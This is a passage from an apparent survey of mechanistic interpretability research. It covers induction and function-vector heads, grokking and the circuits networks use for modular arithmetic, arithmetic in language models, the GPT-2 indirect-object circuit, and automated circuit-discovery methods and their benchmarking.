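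The team also saw evidence that GPT-2 produces the same behaviour by a different method, in which an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head then attends one position further along. Their own models could not use this method because they did not store positions in the residual stream.

### Which heads learn from examples?

"In-context learning" usually refers to few-shot learning, which is more specific than falling loss. A prompt gives several solved examples of a task, and researchers measure how accurately the model answers a new case. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task itself.

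Researchers find such heads by averaging each head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as pairing words with their opposites. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer show the task, replace the head's output with the average, and measure how much the prediction of the right answer recovers. This is activation patching in the denoising direction, with an average instead of a single clean activation.

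Yin and Steinhardt studied twelve models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and found that induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score shared no heads with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. But the two scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating the strongest induction heads may therefore accidentally remove some function-vector heads.

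Ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks. But in models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy severely, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

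The ranking reversed under the loss measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced the difference in loss more than ablating function-vector heads did, although this gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement with earlier work. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design, so the split does not depend on one laboratory's choice of models.

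The comparison covered an ordinary transformer, a model that started shallow and grew by copying its own layers, and a model that applied one block of layers twice. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary transformer did, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting tokens late in a text. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. How much a language model relies on induction heads thus depends partly on how it is built, and a result from one architecture may not hold for another.

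Some function-vector heads may develop from induction heads. Using public training checkpoints of the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first scored highly for induction, but no head changed from function-vector to induction. They suggest that induction is a step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism, though some function-vector heads never scored highly for induction. They also considered whether a head that seems to change is instead polysemantic, performing induction along with something else.

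*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) challenges the stepping-stone idea. The researchers trained models without the loss on any token that induction could predict, which removed most of the incentive to copy. The models formed fewer and weaker induction heads and showed no abrupt change, but they still learned from examples to do tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt. This is better evidence about development than any correlation in timing, because the researchers intervened on training. Some weak induction heads remained, so the result doesn't prove that a model can do entirely without them.

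How much of the 2022 hypothesis is right depends on what counts as induction. Yin and Steinhardt selected heads that literally copy random tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues had proposed a looser process that matches similar items. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes "concept induction heads" that copy ideas spanning several tokens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies heads that perform induction over abstract variables, and argues that their outputs can be treated as function vectors. If so, the induction and function-vector explanations partly describe the same process at different levels of abstraction. The claim that literal copying heads account for most few-shot learning in large models looks wrong.

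Even literal copying may not be confined to a few identifiable heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped heads by the connections in their weights. Ablating one group removed virtually all of a model's ability to repeat a random sequence, but the five heads in it that behaved as induction heads accounted for only 60.8 per cent. Ablating any one of the others had almost no effect, as expected if they were backups. The group result held in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In the larger models, though, a group could contain more than half the heads in a layer, whereas the original circuit had only two heads. Later work on attention features split across several heads addresses a similar difficulty.

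### What the algebra leaves out

The framework's largest omission is the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues thought they could explain less than the remaining third, since many heads interact with MLPs. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, zero ablation of the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while zero ablation of the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The heads alone are therefore not enough, but the larger drop doesn't establish that the MLP does more of the copying, because removing a whole MLP is a much cruder operation than removing one head.

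Path expansion can't continue through an MLP because each neuron applies a nonlinear function, but a researcher can still multiply out the weights on either side of that function. In a one-layer model, the product W_I W_E, where W_I holds the MLP's input weights, gives each token's direct effect on each neuron, and W_I W_OV^h W_E gives the effect of a token that head h attends to. For the last MLP in any model, another product gives each neuron's effect on the logits. These products are useful only if the neurons are interpretable. Elhage and colleagues had little success finding interpretable neurons, apart from some early in the model that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

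The residual stream is no easier to interpret. Its features have no reason to line up with individual dimensions, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream also has too few dimensions to keep the outputs of different neurons separate. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

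Researchers could still trace circuits made mostly of attention heads, and they soon traced a larger one that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Explaining attention in full-sized models took longer, because by the later layers a query or key can contain the output of many MLPs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains where a head attends using interactions between features in its queries and keys, instead of the pairs of tokens that were enough for one-layer models.

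## 2022-2025: Networks that do arithmetic

Researchers had more success with MLP layers in small transformers trained on arithmetic, where they knew in advance what mathematics a solution might use. These networks first attracted attention because they learned in an odd way. *Grokking* (Power, Burda et al., 2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of equations of the form a ∘ b = c and tested it on held-out entries. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to work out any relation between numbers, such as 4 coming after 3, from the table.

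One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. When trained on half the table, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and came close to 100 per cent only after almost a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking. The delay was longer when the network had less training data. When it was learning to combine rearrangements of five objects from 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing another 1 per cent increased the median learning time by 40 to 50 per cent.

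For some tables, the network memorised the entries it was trained on but never learned to predict the others. Even after training on 95 per cent of the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed on the rest. A network that has only memorised may have no circuit to find.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network computes after it has grokked addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network adds roughly as a clock does. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hand's two turns add up and the dial starts again after twelve.

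A smaller case, 3 + 5 modulo 7, shows the steps. The sum is 8, which wraps round to 1.

1. The embedding turns each number n into cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/7. The frequency k sets how many sevenths of a turn separate one number from the next. At k = 1, 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97).
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine the two points using trigonometric identities:
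   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is (0.62, 0.78), the position of 1 on the circle. The output weights then score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). The score is 1 when c is correct. The network adds the scores from several frequencies.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
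|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With only the first frequency, the right answer would score 0.38 higher than 0 and 2. Modulo 113, the margin would be about 0.0015, so the network needs several frequencies that give high scores to different wrong answers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the selection as a kind of lottery, in which the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up with.

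The evidence for this algorithm is about as good as any in the field. Five cosine terms, one per frequency, account for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits badly hurt the network's performance, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all the others at once lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so they seem to be mostly noise. The weights leading from the neurons to the logits use ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers deleted those ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

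Most individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

### Watching the circuit form

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training using two measures. Restricted loss is calculated with only the five key frequencies kept in the logits, so it is low only if the general algorithm works. Excluded loss is calculated on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it is low only if the network has memorised the examples.

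For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, excluded loss fell and restricted loss stayed high, which means the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network replaced memorised answers with the circuit. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The sudden drop in test loss known as grokking came only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, well after the general circuit had formed, when the network removed what was left of the memorised solution.

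The two measures are of limited use as an early warning because researchers must explain the finished network before they can calculate them. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still described grokking as the setting where researchers had demonstrated such measures most completely.

### Why a network abandons a solution that works

By the time the circuit forms, the network already answers its training examples correctly. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why it still switches from a memorising circuit to a general one. They use "circuit" loosely, for any internal mechanism that produces logits. Training rewards larger logits for correct answers, because confidence lowers the loss. Weight decay, a standard part of training, penalises large weights. The network therefore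 ends up relying on the circuit that produces the same logits from smaller weights, even if that circuit is slower to learn.

Memorising more examples requires larger weights to produce the same logits, whereas a general circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two need equally large weights. To check how weight size depends on dataset size, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which the networks could only memorise. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but networks that relied on the trigonometric circuit did not.

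Varma and colleagues' best evidence for the theory is an effect it predicted before anyone had reported it, which they called ungrokking. If a network that has grokked continues training on a small enough part of the same data, memorising becomes more efficient again and the network should lose its ability to generalise. In their experiments, test accuracy fell almost to zero below a certain dataset size, although the network had seen no new or contradictory examples. The threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay, as the theory also predicted.

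Near the threshold, at least six of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples ended with middling test accuracy, one of them at 83 per cent. The theory allowed for such intermediate results but didn't require them, and the researchers guessed that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

The main gap is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their best-known run, on division. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favour more efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay, but they did not test this.

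Other work suggests that circuits are less essential to grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Varma and colleagues consider this compatible with their own account, since very large starting weights could be what makes the general circuit slow to emerge. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden layers in which a circuit could form. Competition between circuits is therefore probably one case of a broader competition between simpler and more complex solutions.

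### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also add without the clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention could add the vectors for a and b but could not do the multiplication that the clock algorithm requires. Both learned to place the numbers on circles.

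The second network used midpoints. On a clock face, the pairs 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 9 and 5 all add up to 2 once the hours wrap round. The midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 1 and 7. Pairs with a different total have midpoints on a different line, so the line determines the sum. The network needs only absolute values to treat both ends of a line alike, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm because the lines divide the disc into slices.

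It has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. On the clock face, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, where all the lines cross. The further apart the two numbers are on the circle, the weaker the signal:

- clock score for c = cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza score for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some come close. The network reduces the resulting errors by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

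The extra factor makes the two algorithms easy to tell apart. In the network with constant attention, the correct answer's logit depended strongly on a − b. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's logits and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent, so a formula for the wrong algorithm can still fit fairly well.

Zhong and colleagues moved a network from one algorithm to the other by adjusting how much attention it could use. More attention favoured the clock, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched. But most of their networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The test for circularity was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular. In others the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional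 curves, and the researchers did not explain those algorithms.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of the same strategy. A number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4, so one could add modulo 12 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 4, then finding the only answer that fits both results. According to the paper, trained networks do this approximately. Each frequency narrows the possible answers to a smaller set, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. This usefully summarizes what the networks have in common, but predicting a particular network's mistakes would still require knowing whether it used midpoints.

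Non-zero numbers can be multiplied modulo a prime by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. So 2 is 3², 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 for a network that receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) accordingly explains a transformer trained on multiplication as a clock that adds exponents. Earlier researchers had kept the numbers in their usual order when they looked for waves in such networks, and reported that the networks used every frequency with no clear pattern. Whether a circuit looks simple can depend on how the researcher orders the inputs.

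### Rearranging five objects

Modular addition is the simplest kind of group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form a more complicated group, in which the order of combining them matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks trained to combine two rearrangements, a and b, use a general form of the clock algorithm. In this account, the network represents each rearrangement by a matrix and multiplies the matrices for a and b. It then multiplies the product by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

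The ablations by Chughtai and colleagues looked convincing. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the main matrix product raised the loss from almost nothing to 7.55, far worse than chance, while removing the parts that matched a or b alone made no difference.

Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. Instead, the neurons tested whether the answer belonged to certain sets of rearrangements, called cosets. One coset is the 24 rearrangements that put object 5 in first place. In a neuron for this coset, input a contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of five classes it belongs to, and input b contributes one of the same five values. The two contributions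 cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement is in the coset, so the neuron fires only when object 5 is not in first place. Neurons for all 25 pairings of object and place are enough to identify any rearrangement.

This account predicted that the network would work better with absolute values in place of ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero both when the contributions cancel and when their sum is negative, so a zero from a single neuron is ambiguous. An absolute value is zero only when they cancel. When Stander and colleagues replaced every ReLU with an absolute value, without retraining, accuracy was perfect and the loss fell. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this result. They also showed that the number of cosets two rearrangements share is correlated with the diagonal total that Chughtai and colleagues had measured, which explains why the earlier evidence had looked so good. The ablations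 had correctly identified which activity mattered but not what it was for, and research on circuits in language models faces the same problem.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams in the dispute had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices in the first account shuffle these vectors among themselves, much as rotating a tetrahedron swaps its corners. This explains why both matrices and cosets seemed to be present.

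Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter standard for judging explanations. They turned each explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and proves a minimum accuracy. Anyone can establish the accuracy by trying every input, so an explanation is useful only if it gives a good guarantee with less work. The program based on their own explanation ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. Even the best available explanation was too incomplete to guarantee 95 per cent accuracy for the remaining networks, although the mathematics of the task is fully understood.

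### Arithmetic in pretrained language models

A language model learns arithmetic as one small part of predicting text, and may do it quite differently from a network trained only on arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only prompts that the model answered correctly, with numbers short enough to be single tokens.

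Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance, a score known as faithfulness. The circuit needed only about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5 per cent) in each of the later MLP layers, though in Llama 3 8B that still adds up to 3,200 neurons for each operator.

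Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. An automated test compared when each neuron fired with when a given rule would apply, and matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one rule. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", each of which makes the right answer a little more likely, rather than a single algorithm or memorised answers.

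*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Kantamneni and Tegmark, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles of several sizes with a straight line, and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already reported that wave-like features were causally important for addition. Nikankin and colleagues objected that the models in that paper had received extra training on arithmetic, and that such features were only part of a more complex mechanism.

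The two findings are easier to reconcile than the two conclusions. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave that repeats every ten numbers, and its ReLU cuts off all but the peaks. The neuron will fire for answers with a particular last digit, so a plot of its activations will look like a narrow rule. A neuron whose input is a much longer wave, or the straight part of the helix, would respond to a range of answers instead. For 226 − 68, a neuron that responds most to answers ending in 8 and another that responds most to 150 to 180 would together leave 158, 168 and 178, and one more range would single out 158. The small networks also seem to add by narrowing down the answer through overlap. Numbers could therefore be stored as waves and still pass through neurons that look like heuristics.

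The disagreement is about whether these neurons together implement one procedure that works for all numbers. Nikankin and colleagues tested their view by ablating the neurons for one rule and comparing accuracy on prompts where the rule did and did not apply. This can show that the neurons matter for the prompts their rule covers, but it can't settle the disagreement, because the neurons in a clock also fire only for some inputs. Removing one wave from the whole model would be more informative. If the model uses a shared algorithm, its mistakes should then repeat in the same pattern across the whole range of numbers, whereas a collection of separate rules should fail unevenly.

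A circuit can also have a high faithfulness score and still contain several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit using a mixture of addition problems and an unrelated task, recalling which object was in which box. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition, as high as a circuit found from addition alone, and 0.70 on the boxes, but most of its edges came from one or the other of two different mechanisms.

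Evidence from training is another reason to doubt that language models learn arithmetic as the small networks do. Nikankin and colleagues found that heuristics were present throughout training, gradually approached their final form, and explained most of the model's arithmetic even early on. They did not see a general circuit replace the heuristics late in training. Varma and colleagues had expected something like this in realistic models, where many circuits of different efficiency develop at different speeds. In their account, grokking is sudden because the small networks have no intermediate circuits between memorising and the general solution.

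## 2022-2026: Circuits for single behaviours in language models

Language models learn thousands of behaviours besides arithmetic, and researchers have mostly explained them one at a time. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour back from the output to the names in the sentence, and many later studies use the same approach.

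A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. To test the model, the researchers filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

### Working back from the answer

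Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They looked for the heads that affect the logits directly, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They used path patching, with one head as the sender and a later part of the model as the receiver. The contrasting sentence used the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the sentence doesn't indicate who receives the drink.

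1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, but take the sender's output from the three-name run and hold every other head at its original output. Record what the receiver computes from this.
3. Run the original sentence once more with the receiver set to the recorded value. Recompute everything after it and see how far the logit difference falls.

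Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any influence that travels through a third head. The MLP layers are not held fixed, so influence that passes through them still counts as direct.

With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Three of them, the name movers, attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and copy her name into the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's output-value matrix. The name was among the top five logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

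The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Attention depends on queries and keys, so they used path patching to find heads that affect the name movers' queries. They found four, which they called S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but their output includes the position of the first, so an earlier head must have written that information at the second "John". The researchers traced it back to three kinds of head in the first seven layers.

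| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | the word before "went" was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | this name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | the same, found by a different route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | which name and position to avoid |
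| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | little, unless the name movers are missing |

Unexpectedly, the induction heads' output in this circuit serves as a pointer to the first "John". In the two-layer models, induction heads copied the token they attended to, which here would be "went". A head's behaviour on random tokens therefore doesn't fully show what it contributes elsewhere.

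The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" itself or from the place where it first stood. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations swapped the positions of the two names, and others changed the names but kept the positions. A simple sum fitted the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

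Each signal is 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it concerns an unrelated name. If only the position signal is reversed, the formula gives −1.32 (the measured value was −0.99), so the model gives "John" the higher probability even though the name signal is still correct. Adding words to the start of the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the position signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John".

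### What the circuit recovers

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each head matters at only one or a few words, so the circuit includes just 1.1 per cent of all head-position pairs. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other pair with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87 per cent of its original value.

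The MLP layers stayed active throughout. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first destroyed the behaviour. The 87 per cent is therefore the share that remains when the 26 heads run with all the MLPs intact, and what the MLPs do remains unexplained. Backup heads also complicate the score. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated.

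If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

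### Pruning one edge at a time

Finding the 26 heads took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats heads and MLP layers as nodes. Because every component reads from the residual stream, each node has an edge to all later ones, and GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges in total. ACDC then prunes them:

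1. Start with the whole graph, at the output.
2. Take one edge into the current node and replace what it carries with its value on the contrasting input.
3. Compare the output probabilities with the full model's, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. When no incoming edges are left to test, move to the next node back towards the input.

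Deleted edges keep their replaced values, so each edge is tested with all earlier deletions in place. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. The order of testing can also change the result. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, the algorithm deletes the first one it tests and keeps the second, and the final graph doesn't show that the deleted edge would also have been enough.

ACDC did well on the greater-than task, in which the model continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. It kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, it tended to miss the negative name movers, which are heads that hurt the right answer. This is expected when ACDC tries to preserve the logit difference, because deleting such a head improves the score. With KL divergence as the measure, it recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.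 Results on several tasks also depended heavily on the contrasting input and the choice of measure.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when an activation changes slightly, so multiplying it by the full change gives an estimate of the effect of a patch:

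estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient at the clean activation

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to edges and keeps those with the largest estimated effects.

The estimate is exact only if the score changes along a straight line. It fails in the exclusive-or network, whose output is the count minus twice the AND neuron. If (0,0) is the clean input and (1,1) the corrupted one, patching only the sum x1 + x2 that the AND neuron receives, and not the count neuron, raises that sum from 0 to 2. This turns the AND neuron on and changes the output from 0 to −2. But at a sum of 0 the neuron is well below its threshold, so a slight increase does nothing and the gradient is 0. The estimated effect is therefore 2 × 0 = 0, and attribution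 patching would discard a connection that matters.

Swapping the two inputs makes the estimate too large instead. At (1,1) the gradient is −2, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × (−2) = 4. The true effect is 2, because the neuron switches off halfway through the change and stays off.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repaired this with integrated gradients, a technique from the older work on heat maps. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average over several blends of the two inputs:

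estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × average gradient between the inputs

They found that five blends were enough in practice. In the exclusive-or network, five blends give these results:

| Clean input | Corrupted input | True effect | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,1) | −2 | 0 | −1.6 |
| (1,1) | (0,0) | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |

More blends would bring the last column closer to the true effects. EAP-IG also works with scores that EAP can't use, such as KL divergence. The KL divergence between the full model and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient at the clean input is also zero and EAP would rate every edge as useless. EAP-IG uses gradients at points between the inputs, where they are not zero.

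Errors of this kind are common in real models. On a task about Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP's estimates and the true effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the true size. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering the circuits that people had found by hand. EAP only has to rank edges, so it can tolerate large errors in its estimates of their effects. Syed and colleagues did better still on the documentation task by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

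Agreement with a manually identified circuit is a questionable standard, though, because people miss edges and include unnecessary ones. Hanna and colleagues instead compared the circuits' faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, even where both overlapped heavily with the reference circuits. Circuits built from true patching effects were sometimes more faithful than either.

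### Judging edges together

Even true patching effects can mislead when edges are patched one at a time. In the earlier case where (0,0) is clean and (1,1) is corrupted, patching only x1's edge into the AND neuron raises the sum to 1, which is too low to turn the neuron on. The same is true of x2's edge. Each edge has zero effect alone, but patching both changes the output by −2. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that when two edges enter the same component, their joint effect can include a term that is absent from both individual effects.

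Learned edge masks avoid this by adjusting all the edges at once. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its clean activation gets through, with a replacement activation making up the rest. Gradient descent tunes these numbers to match the full model's output while keeping as few edges as possible. The researcher then keeps only the edges with high values. The approach has worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. But it needs a trainable number for every possible edge, and training can settle on a poor solution.

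### How the methods rank

Until 2025, researchers tested each new method on their own choice of tasks and scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, put the methods on a common footing with four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Their models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For each circuit they calculated:

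faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is a logit difference, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. They then plotted faithfulness for circuits containing 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges and took two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and it rewards methods for finding parts that help with the task. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so a perfect score is 0. It rewards methods for matching the model, including the parts that hurt performance on the task.

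| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| True patching effects, edge by edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The table shows the distance, so lower is better. EAP-IG was the best method on average by both scores. Whole components did badly, probably because including a head means counting all its outgoing edges. Oddly, true patching did best on GPT-2 small but failed on Qwen, even though EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues point out that true patching is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and that it still measures each edge's effect separately.

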